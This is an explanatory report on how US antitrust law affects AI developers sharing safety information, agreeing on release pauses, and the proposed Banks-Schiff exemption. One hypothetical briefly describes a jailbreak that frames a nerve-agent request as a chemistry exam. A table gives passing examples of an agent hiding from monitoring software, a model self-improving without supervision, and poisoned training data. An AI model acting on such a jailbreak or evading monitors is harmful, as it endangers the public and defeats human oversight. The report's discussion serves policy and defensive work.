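An exchange of information can be evidence of a hidden agreement. If two rivals swap price lists on Monday and both raise their prices on Tuesday, a court may infer that they agreed to. The exchange can also be unlawful in itself, even if the rivals never agreed on prices, because a seller who knows that its rival plans no discounts can safely stop offering its own, and customers then pay more.

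The leading cases mostly concern prices and wages.

| Case | What competitors exchanged | Result | What it turned on |
|---|---|---|---|
| *American Column & Lumber v. United States* (1921) | Detailed reports on each hardwood producer's prices, sales, stocks and output | Unlawful | The organisers used the reports and regular meetings to urge members to limit production |
| *Maple Flooring Manufacturers' Association v. United States* (1925) | Average costs, freight rates and summaries of past sales | Lawful | The summaries did not single out members and were available to the public, and there was no proof of an agreement on prices |
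| *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969) | The latest price charged or quoted to a particular customer, on request | Unlawful | A few companies sold nearly identical boxes, and the exchange kept prices stable |
| *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) | Plasterboard makers' current price offers, checked by telephone | Convictions reversed | Prosecutors had to prove intent; the Court added that exchanging prices is not automatically unlawful |
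| *Todd v. Exxon* (2001, federal appeals court) | Oil companies' detailed data on current and planned salaries | Suit allowed to continue | The data were recent, specific and hidden from employees, and the employers met to discuss them |

In *Gypsum*, the Supreme Court named the structure of the industry and the nature of the information as the most important factors. The first counts against frontier AI companies because only a handful compete at the top, so their case depends on the nature of what they share. Courts worry most about competitively sensitive information, which could help rivals align their conduct. Examples include prices, costs, output and release plans, and the wording of a jailbreak is far removed from these.

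Madhavi Singh, however, argues in the University of Chicago's ProMarket that Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave more than 40 companies access to its Mythos model, could break Section 1. She says that exchanging technical data and best practices within a private group might lead the partners to align their market behaviour. She doesn't identify any price or product decision that they have aligned, so her argument shows a possible risk more than a likely violation.

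### Why safety is a weak defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition generally produces better results, and the engineers could not ask a court to overrule that decision for their profession.

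The Court was just as strict in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). Lawyers in Washington who defended poor people had refused new cases until the city paid them more. They argued that higher fees would mean better legal representation, but the Court still applied the per se rule.

A further, practical objection is that a judge who accepted the defence would have to decide how much competition to give up for how much safety. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts, argues that such balancing is beyond the expertise of the antitrust agencies and would invite similar claims for many other social aims. Another points to a long history of industries adopting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

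Companies can still defend an agreement on safety grounds when it makes their products better. If two developers share a filter that blocks more requests about biological weapons, each can offer a safer product, and a court can count that benefit under the rule of reason. The companies would have a much harder time persuading a court that competing less would make their models safer.

In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Felstead considers whether frontier AI might be an exception. Its worst risks could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from an AI company. A court might therefore be more lenient toward a monitored pause that begins only when a model fails a safety test. But he thinks a company's lawyers would hesitate to rely on this, since the company could face years of litigation before learning whether a court agreed.

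### A jailbreak and its fix

Suppose developer A discovers that its model will explain how to make a nerve agent if the request looks like a chemistry exam. Developer A sends the wording to developer B, a competitor, along with a filter that stops the attack. B finds that its own model has the same weakness and installs a version of the filter.

The rule of reason applies, and the companies would almost certainly win. Company A's message contains no prices, customer names or launch plans. Company B decides for itself how to respond, and its users get a safer product. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares such exchanges to the sharing of technical data on cyberattacks, which the Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

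The answer would change if A and B agreed on a commercial response. Agreeing to remove chemistry help from their cheaper subscriptions would limit output, and agreeing to add the cost of the filter to their prices would be price fixing. Both agreements would probably be unlawful per se, though either company could lawfully take the same step alone.

Companies outside the exchange might also have a complaint. Singh warns that a closed group can give its members a head start in securing their products, and that courts could treat this as a joint refusal to deal with rivals. She gives the example of Google, which could use Mythos to secure its browser before smaller competitors could do the same. But under *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), courts automatically condemn a group for excluding a competitor only if the group has market power or controls something that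 competitors need. A single jailbreak is unlikely to meet that condition. A large collection shared only among the biggest developers might come closer, so the Forum could reduce its legal risk by admitting any developer that meets objective security requirements.

### A dangerous unreleased model and its launch date

In the second case, A's tests show that its next model can guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus. The result crosses the threshold at which A's own rules require stronger safeguards. A tells B about the result and adds that it will launch the model on 3 March.

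A court would probably apply the rule of reason to this exchange as well, but the outcome is less certain. The test result helps safety because B may be training a similar model and can now check it for the same ability. But B also learns how far A's research has advanced. Mondaq treats discussions of model capabilities and release timing as more competitively sensitive than technical warnings about threats.

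The launch date is the main problem because it is a specific, secret fact about a competitor's future conduct in an industry with few competitors. If B knows it has until March, it may put off its own launch, which would delay a new product for customers. Or it may cut short its safety tests to launch in February, which could make the public less safe.

If A left out its launch date, the exchange would look much more like sharing a jailbreak. B can test its model's knowledge of viruses without knowing that date. A could also withhold the model's name, or give the full result to an intermediary that passes on only the warning. The 2025 agreement already helps because it forbids recipients from using safety information to plan their own releases.

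The risk would rise sharply if the two companies discussed what B should do next. Suppose B replied that it would wait if A did, and both then delayed their launches. A court could infer an agreement on timing and apply the per se rule.

### An agreement to hold back a release

Now suppose A and B promise each other that neither will release its next model until both have reliable safeguards against biological misuse. Because they are competitors agreeing to limit what they sell, a court would probably treat the promise as an output restriction that is unlawful per se. Holland & Knight doubts that any safety justification, "however compelling", would save such an agreement if a court saw it as a bare restriction on output.

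The companies could argue that the per se rule should not apply to them. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football, the Supreme Court did not apply it to a limit on output, because a sports league cannot exist without some agreement among the teams. Courts may also decline to apply the rule to types of arrangement they have little experience with, such as pauses in AI development. But even under the rule of reason, A and B would have to show a benefit for competition, and *Professional Engineers* rules out their most natural argument, that a pause would improve safety.

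The answer depends on who decides to delay the release. Felstead illustrates this with a proposal by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, under which developers would pause work on models that fail tests for dangerous capabilities. He assesses four versions:

- Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure, whether to pause. This carries little risk because there is no agreement.
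- The developers sign a contract to pause. This carries a considerable risk of a per se violation.
- Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which tells all of them to pause if one model fails. One company's failure still limits another's output, but objective tests by an independent auditor would strengthen the case for the rule of reason.
- A law requires the pause. Developers that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

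A contract would be more effective than a voluntary pause because companies could check on one another and penalise anyone who broke it. Felstead points out that this monitoring and these penalties would also help a plaintiff prove an unlawful agreement.

More modest delays raise the same problem. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes a case in which several companies want to give the government more than the 30 days of early access in the June executive order, but each fears falling behind the others. They could solve this by agreeing to wait, but that agreement might be an unlawful limit on output. The article describes a similar risk if companies jointly restrict new models to trusted partners at first to slow down adversarial distillation.

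### Has the law deterred sharing?

The most direct evidence comes from Meserole, who told Congress in June 2026 that the Forum's members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, according to Just Security. Antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it at all.

Companies can identify copiers by comparing technical traces such as network addresses or hashed prompts, which are coded versions of users' requests that can be matched without revealing the text. Rivals take a much greater legal risk if they agree to counter the copying by closing the same customers' accounts or restricting the same features.

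Meserole represents companies that would benefit from more legal protection, so his testimony is not neutral, but it is more useful than a general complaint because he named a subject and described what the members had and had not discussed. Just Security goes beyond his evidence in claiming that American companies are not collaborating to stop distillation. Bloomberg's April report of an exchange on detection contradicts this claim, and Just Security acknowledges that the Forum has organised several exchanges. The testimony shows that the law limited cooperation on distillation, but not that it prevented cooperation entirely.

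OpenAI's Chris Lehane said on 15 September 2026 that the company did not need an antitrust waiver to coordinate with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety, according to NDTV Profit. He compared OpenAI's talks with them to cooperation on safety among airlines.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei seemed to disagree. In an essay published three days earlier, he wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". But Amodei wanted companies to coordinate on the pace of development, possibly by limiting the computing power used for training. The talks Lehane described appear to concern cooperation on safety, not a joint slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Both men could be right, because existing law treats these two activities very differently.

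Lehane's statement shows that at least one large developer is willing to talk to rivals without special protection. But the talks may not cover everything useful for safety, since OpenAI's lawyers may have excluded the difficult subjects in advance.

### Legal risk

Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, said in September 2026 that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work", Mondaq reports. He added that AI companies do not need to coordinate to offer safe products. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, also suggested that existing law leaves enough room for safety work. In a September Law360 article, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller agrees that developers have more room than the debate over a waiver suggests.

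The lack of known cases supports those who think the legal risk is low. Just Security, which argues in detail that the law deters cooperation, cites no prosecution or private suit over sharing AI safety information, and neither do Felstead's 2026 articles or Singh's warning about Glasswing. This is only limited reassurance, because outsiders rarely learn what companies exchange in confidence, and cautious companies give plaintiffs little to sue over.

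In April 2026, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Antitrust Division, declined to comment directly on the reported cooperation against distillation but said his team monitored such matters in AI, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). He also said he was open to "creative solutions". A company lawyer could read his remarks as encouraging cooperation or as warning against it.

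The legal risk appears low for sharing technical warnings but high for agreeing on release dates, so antitrust law is a weak explanation for why a company would not share an ordinary jailbreak.

### Uncertainty and the cost of legal review

Companies may hold back safety information even when they would probably win in court. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies hesitated to share information about cyberattacks because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies considered most of that sharing lawful, so the hesitation came from uncertainty about the law.

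There are signs of the same problem in AI. In 2024, Anthropic asked the government to clarify which kinds of safety coordination the law permits. That year the research organisation LawAI predicted that cautious in-house lawyers would allow little contact between ordinary employees of competing companies. According to Just Security, employees of leading developers often say off the record that their lawyers' concerns are a central reason for the lack of cooperation. Readers cannot check these anonymous accounts, and the article's authors helped develop the proposed law they recommend. Their claim is still plausible, because a company lawyer is more likely to be blamed for approving an exchange that leads to a lawsuit than for blocking a warning to a competitor.

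One of the Chamber of Commerce's contributors opposed an exemption but acknowledged that fear of legal risk might discourage useful cooperation. The most common view in the survey was that Congress should not create an exemption but that guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. In December 2024, the agencies added to the uncertainty by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Kanter, who now considers such uncertainty unnecessary, led one of them, the Antitrust Division, at the time.

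Legal review also takes time, even when the lawyers approve. An engineer who finds a jailbreak may want to call a colleague at another company that day, but she may not bother if she first has to explain it to a lawyer and wait for the lawyer to study the facts. Just Security argues that the burden is heavier for start-ups, which have fewer lawyers.

The 2025 agreement took a year of legal work, which gives some idea of this cost. Now that the Forum's members have it, each further exchange under it should need much less review, but a company outside the Forum would have to start from the beginning. For the six members, legal costs therefore explain the slow start better than they explain any failure to share jailbreaks today.

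In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have led OpenAI and Anthropic to limit their joint tests in 2025 to models they had already released. But either company might have refused to show a competitor its next product for purely commercial reasons.

### Antitrust as an excuse

Critics suspect the companies exaggerate the legal problem. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, stressing that this was his personal opinion, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Cohere co-founder Aidan Gomez objected that a few commercially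 aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

These critics mainly worry that large developers could use an exemption to keep out competitors. That danger would exist even if company lawyers had sincere concerns about antitrust law. To show that antitrust law is merely an excuse, critics would need evidence that companies cite the law but do little to resolve their doubts.

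Woodward said on 17 September 2026 that any frontier developer with a concern could meet with his department, but that none had asked to. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* quotes him as saying that the companies had not approached his office. By then the Forum was three years old, and Anthropic had been asking for clarity since at least 2024. The companies could also have requested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge a planned arrangement. Just Security objects that these letters often take months, which is too slow for an urgent warning. That delay matters less for a standing arrangement like the 2025 agreement, which took about a year to prepare. Singh notes that the department issued such letters quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, when medical suppliers needed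 to work together.

Woodward's complaint may soon have become outdated. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. That is a much larger request than permission to share jailbreaks.

Just Security acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. A company might cite antitrust law to justify withholding information it would rather keep private anyway, such as a flaw that would embarrass it in front of customers. Clear guidance would help to separate legal caution from self-interest. If the agencies confirmed that companies may share a certain kind of warning, a company that still withheld it could no longer cite antitrust risk as the reason.

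## Should safety cooperation get antitrust protection?

When doubts about antitrust law made companies hesitate to warn one another about cyberattacks, the US antitrust agencies issued a reassuring statement in 2014, and Congress passed a law the following year. Supporters of new protection for AI companies want the government to repeat both steps. Sceptics answer that the law already permits honest safety work and that an exemption could protect a cartel.

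### The cybersecurity precedent

In a joint statement on 10 April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC wrote that they "do not believe that antitrust is – or should be – a roadblock" to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Mondaq explains that they meant technical material, such as defensive measures and threat signatures (patterns that identify a known attack). Their reassurance did not cover prices, costs, customers or strategic plans.

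The statement could not prevent private or state lawsuits, and twenty months later Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act). It gives companies that share cyber threat data four main protections:

- **Antitrust:** Companies do not break antitrust law by exchanging threat data or helping one another against attacks, if they do so for cybersecurity purposes.
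- **Other lawsuits:** Courts must promptly dismiss suits against a company for sharing threat data in the way the Act prescribes.
- **Secrecy:** Data that a company gives the federal government is exempt from public records requests, and the company keeps its trade secret protection and legal privilege.
- **Regulation:** Governments generally may not use the data to take enforcement action against the company's lawful activities.

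In return, companies must remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. Just Security says that the Act made antitrust law far clearer, though it may not have changed much about what the law allowed.

The Act protects information about threats to computer systems, which is only part of what AI developers need to share. A warning about hackers who steal model weights would qualify. A jailbreak might also qualify, as a way around a security control. But the Act probably doesn't cover a test showing that a model can help a beginner grow a dangerous virus, or evidence that a model can improve itself without supervision, because neither reveals an attack on a computer.

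Adversarial distillation is harder to classify because a copier may use paid accounts and ordinary-looking requests. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat data. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said he thought he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what companies need for AI, but he wanted Congress to add definitions for distillation and similar attacks.

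### Will the 2015 Act survive?

Congress gave the Act a ten-year term, which ended on 30 September 2025. The Act has lapsed twice since then, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), and Congress has revived it only through short extensions in funding bills. The latest extension runs until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

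By early December Congress had not extended the Act beyond that date. Lawmakers had not even agreed on overall spending totals for the next funding bill, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'*. Congress could still pass another stopgap into January or March 2027 with narrow extensions of expiring laws, as Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) predicted in October.

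Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a longer renewal over an issue that has little to do with cybersecurity. He wants an amendment that would stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The House put an extension through 2035 into its annual defense bill, and 35 business associations asked congressional leaders on 1 November to keep it there, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House provision would also define AI and address its use for cybersecurity, but it would not extend the Act to biological risks or loss of control.

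Daniel told Roll Call he had not seen "too much change" in sharing during the year of uncertainty, although the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting. This suggests that established exchanges can continue despite some legal doubt, but the evidence is weak because the short extensions kept the protections in force for much of that year. His remark about new organisations matters more for AI, because most AI developers have no established exchange.

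### Guidance from the antitrust agencies

A new statement from the Justice Department and the FTC would be the quickest way to reduce the uncertainty. The agencies need to replace their 2000 collaboration guidelines anyway, because they withdrew them in December 2024.

In February 2026 the agencies asked for public comments on a replacement. RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and several others responded by asking for guidance on AI security, Just Security reports. The agencies were still working on the replacement in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In September the Justice Department's Stanley Woodward cited the 2014 statement when discussing cooperation on AI safety, and the press reported that his department was considering updated guidance. The agencies had not announced a replacement by early December.

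Good guidance could answer company lawyers' practical questions. For example, the agencies could confirm that a developer may send a rival the wording of a jailbreak, and warn against including a launch date. Judges do not have to follow such guidance, but Mondaq notes that they may find it persuasive in private and state cases.

Only Congress can create an antitrust exemption, so guidance cannot do so. Mondaq draws a comparison with a January 2025 FTC statement on antitrust law and workers who organise. In that statement, the FTC could explain how it interpreted an existing exemption but could not add a new one.

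The agencies can also change guidance without Congress. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey sees this as an advantage, because rules in a statute may become obsolete as the technology develops. But a company planning a long-term exchange has less reason to welcome this flexibility, because the agencies may withdraw guidance long before they replace it, as the withdrawal of the 2000 guidelines showed.

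### Review letters, research ventures and defense agreements

A company that wants an answer about its own plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter or the FTC for an advisory opinion. Several of the Chamber's contributors thought these procedures were well suited to AI safety, though one asked for "prompt (!)" replies and another doubted that today's agencies would handle the matter well. A letter covers only the arrangement the company described and, like guidance, does not prevent private suits.

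Congress wrote the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to protect joint ventures in research and production, and organisations that develop standards. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, and members that notify the government in time owe a successful plaintiff only its actual losses instead of triple that amount. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* calls this protection partial because members can still lose in court.

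Just Security objects that AI researchers often need to cooperate informally and quickly, so they would have no formal venture to register. That objection applies less to the Forum, whose members already have a written agreement. Whether exchanging jailbreaks would count as joint research is a separate legal question, which might depend on how much work the members do together. A promise to delay products would fit the law's purpose much less well.

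Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers stronger protection, but the government has to take the first step. The process, as another Mondaq article describes it, works as follows:

1. The president initiates a voluntary agreement among companies, usually through an agency that acts as its sponsor.
2. The companies and officials work out the terms in meetings that are public unless defense or confidentiality requires otherwise.
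3. The attorney general consults the FTC chairman and decides whether the agreement is necessary for national defense and whether a less restrictive arrangement would do.
4. The government ordinarily publishes the approved agreement, and the attorney general reports on its effects every year.

Companies are then protected for actions that follow the agreement, unless they purposely violate antitrust law. No court has published a decision on how far this protection reaches.

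President Trump has used Section 708 twice in his second term, for munitions and for nuclear fuel. The munitions agreements may let competing manufacturers exchange data about supply chains and coordinate production. An agreement among AI developers to counter foreign theft of their models would have a clear link to national defense. The link would be weaker for sharing information about, for example, a chatbot that encourages delusions. The process would be far too slow for a single jailbreak, but it could cover a permanent exchange or an agreed delay. The attorney general's review would be most valuable for an agreed delay.

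### What would the Banks-Schiff bill protect?

On 23 July 2026, U.S. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which would create a specific antitrust exemption for AI. Representatives Bob Latta, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, joined them as sponsors. The bill would protect companies that exchange information or assistance about certain AI security risks, or that agree to delay or limit AI to reduce those risks. "Assistance" includes software, hardware, data and staff, so a company could lend engineers to a rival as well as warn it about a risk.

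#### Six covered risks

The table lists the risks in the bill and gives an illustrative example of each.

| Covered risk | Information that companies might share |
|---|---|
| China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or a body that one of them controls, steals, distills or otherwise exploits AI in a way that significantly threatens national security | Details of accounts that a foreign intelligence service uses to copy a model |
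| AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon | Test questions that reveal dangerous knowledge about viruses |
| AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a significant effect on security or public health | A method that makes an agent shut down equipment at a power station |
| AI substantially reduces people's ability to monitor, control or switch it off | A technique that an agent used to hide from monitoring software |
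| AI improves itself, or helps other AI improve, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of the harms above | Results showing that a model can train a more dangerous successor without supervision |
| AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of one of these harms or benefits one of the four countries | A backdoor that an attacker has planted in widely used training data |

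This list matches the Forum's capabilities of concern fairly closely, but it is narrower than the pledge. A jailbreak that helps users write fraudulent emails would count as an attempt to circumvent safeguards under the pledge, but the bill probably would not cover it.

The Forum's members have reported antitrust trouble mainly over distillation, which the bill names. But the bill would not necessarily cover every case of copying by a Chinese laboratory. A private laboratory is not automatically under government control, so a company would have to show such control, a benefit to one of the four countries, or a substantial risk of another listed harm. Copying by a commercial rival in a friendly country would qualify only if it created such a risk.

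#### "Exclusive purpose"

The bill requires companies to act for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, but it allows other purposes if they make up no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action. It sets no percentage, so judges would have to decide where the limit is.

This test could be hard to meet for exchanges about distillation, which costs developers revenue as well as creating security risks. If several companies shared details of copiers' accounts, a plaintiff could argue that protecting profits was a substantial part of their purpose. An exchange about nerve agents would be easier to defend because the companies have little commercial reason for it.

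#### Internal controls

A company that receives information must use it for security purposes and have "reasonable internal controls" to limit other uses. For example, it could keep a rival's test questions on a server that its product team cannot access. A recipient that ignored these conditions would lose its protection, but the sender would not automatically lose its own.

The 2025 agreement already restricts recipients to nine safety and security uses. The bill would go further by making protection depend on the steps a company takes to enforce such limits among its own staff.

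#### Burden of proof

The exemption would be an affirmative defense, so a company accused of an antitrust violation would have to show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and solely for the purpose the exemption covers. Plaintiffs could still sue, and the company might have to hand over internal messages to prove its motives.

This protects the public from companies that use safety as a pretext, but it reduces the certainty that supporters want from the bill. A lawyer could tell an engineer that an exchange was probably exempt but could not promise that the company would avoid a trial.

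#### Excluded conduct

The bill does not permit companies to use an information exchange to fix prices, divide markets, monopolise, organise a boycott or share prices and costs. The 2015 Act has similar limits, but it also does not permit companies to exchange customer lists or information about future competitive planning. The bill omits these two limits because companies need to compare accounts to find copiers and discuss future releases to agree on a delay. But the omission leaves "exclusive purpose" as the main safeguard against companies exchanging ordinary business plans.

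The list also applies only to exchanges of information, not to agreements to delay or limit AI. This could matter to smaller firms that build products on other companies' models. If the largest developers agreed to supply a new model only to trusted partners, excluded firms might call it a boycott, but the bill's ban on boycotts would not apply. They would have to argue that the developers' real purpose was commercial.

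#### Prior notice of agreed delays

Under the bill, companies would have to send the head of the Antitrust Division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction before they begin a joint delay or restriction. They would not need approval, and the bill sets no waiting period, so they could file the notice and start the delay on the same day.

The department would have to keep the notice from the public and could use it only to decide whether to seek an injunction. Secrecy may be necessary if the notice describes an undisclosed danger. But the bill does not provide for a public summary, so customers and competitors might never learn that several companies had agreed to hold back their products.

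#### Injunctions

The attorney general could ask a court to stop a joint action that violated antitrust law. The exemption would not prevent this if the companies failed to prove their good faith and exclusive purpose. Even if they proved both, a court could stop them if the attorney general showed that their actions would probably increase the covered risks overall. For example, a delay might increase those risks if it kept a useful defensive tool from hospitals while attackers already had something similar.

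Under the bill, the attorney general cannot override the exemption solely because the cooperation harms competition, so companies would remain protected even if a genuine safety delay raised prices sharply. Section 708, by contrast, requires the attorney general to first consider whether a less restrictive arrangement would achieve the same aim.

#### Other legal risks

The bill lifts only antitrust liability. It covers federal antitrust law and, through a definition borrowed from the 2015 Act, state antitrust laws to the extent that they don't conflict with federal law. A developer that told a rival about a dangerous capability would have an antitrust defense, but it could still be liable if sharing the information broke a privacy law, an export control or a customer's contract. The bill also omits the 2015 Act's broader protection against lawsuits and its limits on what regulators may do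 with shared data.

### Did the exemption enter the defense bill?

Congress passes a defense policy bill every year, so lawmakers often try to attach proposals that would struggle to pass alone. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported for Semafor on 17 September that senators "had secured" a narrow exemption for AI companies in the bill earlier that year. Her headline uses the more cautious "sought", which does not imply that they succeeded. The report supports the claim that senators won some agreement on an exemption, but does not establish that it survived later negotiations.

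Any exemption that senators had secured was more likely to be in the Senate's draft defense bill than in a bill that either chamber had passed. The House passed its version on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Banks-Schiff bill was introduced the next day, although lawmakers could have agreed on similar wording earlier. The full Senate had not begun debating its own version, because a vote to proceed had failed by 50 to 46 on 14 July.

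The final defense bill was still open to changes on 1 December, so Congress had not enacted an antitrust exemption through it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to add AI chip export restrictions to the bill.

If the current Congress ends without passing the Banks-Schiff bill, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Whitesides, a House sponsor, is to lead a new bipartisan caucus on AI safety with two colleagues, and the caucus may help the bill. The change of control might also end the deadlock over the 2015 Act.

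### The case for an exemption

Supporters of antitrust protection describe a collective-action problem. A developer that restricts a powerful model to a few trusted customers achieves little if a competitor immediately sells an equally powerful one to everyone, so the two developers would have to agree on the restriction.

An article in Just Security by members of the Law Reform Institute applies this argument to distillation. It cites Meserole's testimony that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that copying has helped cut the lead to four to six months. The British AI Security Institute found a smaller change in a related measure, the gap in cyber capabilities between openly released and closed models. Open models were 6 to 10 months behind in 2025 and 4 to 7 months behind in mid-2026. These figures show that the gap has narrowed, but not how much distillation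 contributed, since foreign and open developers also improve their own methods.

The argument for speed is stronger. Twenty months passed between the 2014 statement and the 2015 Act, and AI developers now release several generations of models in that time. The institute welcomes agency guidance but thinks companies also need a statute, because guidance cannot stop private plaintiffs from suing. It argues that small developers would benefit too, since the bill would protect companies that do not belong to the Forum. The institute advised the bill's sponsors and publicly supports the bill, so its claim that abuse would be "highly unlikely" deserves some caution.

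Anthropic is the most prominent company to ask for legal protection. In his September essay, Dario Amodei requested a narrow waiver with the same general aim as the senators' bill, but his request did not commit him to every clause of it. OpenAI, by contrast, sees no need for a waiver for its own safety talks.

### The case against

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson gave the best-known objection in September 2026: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." In business, a moat is a barrier that protects an established company from competitors. Ferguson is concerned that large developers could ask for rules that are expensive to follow, then use an exemption to agree among themselves how fast the industry should move. A start-up would have to pay for compliance with no say in the agreement.

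Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson is suspicious of exemptions that would let companies agree on limits to AI development. Companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption may sincerely believe that both would reduce risk, but the combination would still benefit the largest companies.

Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, also rejects the need for special treatment. She argued that existing laws can deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products" and that AI is not exempt from them. Her argument is stronger for a company that wants permission to delay an unsafe product, which it can already do alone, than for one that wants to warn competitors about a jailbreak but fears a private lawsuit.

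Smaller firms such as Cohere, whose co-founder has criticised the idea of a waiver, have a more direct interest in the dispute. The Banks-Schiff bill would let smaller developers use the same exemption as larger ones, but it would not oblige larger developers to include them in an exchange, and the exemption would do little for a firm that was left out.

Some of the Chamber's contributors distrust Congress more than they distrust the companies. One expected any single exemption written by Congress to be incoherent. Another preferred direct regulation of frontier models before release, under which companies would follow public rules instead of deciding among themselves when to slow down. But such rules would take time to write and would not by themselves help an engineer share an urgent warning.

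### Threat data divides them less than a slowdown

Both sides accept that competitors should be able to exchange technical warnings. Mondaq finds that American enforcers appear to agree that existing law leaves room for exchanging threat data and for joint testing. Just Security likewise presumes that some of this sharing is already legal. The two sides disagree mainly about whether companies need a statute to feel safe sharing. A narrow exemption would probably do little harm to competition and would give companies a defense against the private and state lawsuits that guidance cannot prevent.

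Agreements to slow down are more controversial than information sharing, because many sceptics think such agreements should remain illegal. In October the administration called the companies' bid for a slowdown exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360. The Banks-Schiff bill protects both activities in the same section, so senators who want to help engineers share jailbreaks would also have to accept secret notices and joint delays that need no approval.

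Congress could protect information sharing without also protecting joint delays. The clause on exchanging information would be enough for the 2023 pledge, which does not mention delays. Lawmakers who also want to allow joint delays could require the attorney general's approval in advance, as Section 708 does, and the publication of at least a summary of each agreement.

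## What do confidentiality and self-interest keep back?

Even with full antitrust protection, a developer would still have reasons not to warn its competitors about a dangerous capability. The warning might reveal how the company built its model, expose its users' data, give evidence to a future plaintiff or help an attacker who got hold of it. The developer would also have to spend time and money on the warning, while its competitors got most of the benefit.

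### Trade secrets

Safety findings can reveal how a company built its model and how far the company has advanced. Full test transcripts may show how the model reasons, and a detailed account of an attack may expose the design of the filters that failed. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) adds that leaked results can point competitors toward research they would not otherwise have considered promising. It also notes that safety and capabilities research overlap, because work that makes a model safer tends to make it more reliable.

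US law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. A company that publishes the design of a filter therefore permanently loses this protection, but it can usually share the design with a competitor that has promised confidentiality without losing it. A contract can name the employees who may read the material, forbid copying, require deletion after use and provide for damages if the recipient leaks it. The 2025 agreement also includes a fixed list of permitted uses.

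A contract cannot undo a leak, and competitors may lawfully discover the same thing themselves. But companies can give many warnings without revealing their most valuable secrets. A jailbreak is a weak trade secret because any customer might find it by experimenting. The training method that left the model vulnerable may be worth a great deal, but the sender can leave it out of the warning. Trade secrecy is therefore a poor reason to withhold the flaw itself, though it is a good reason to withhold an explanation of how the flaw arose.

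Thurnherr warns that companies may stop sharing information with a government institute that passes it on too widely. If no law requires companies to share, the institute may not even know what to ask for.

### Requests for government files

Anyone can request a US federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. A competitor or journalist could therefore ask CAISI for what a developer has told it. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the Act, Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from someone else and that is "privileged or confidential".

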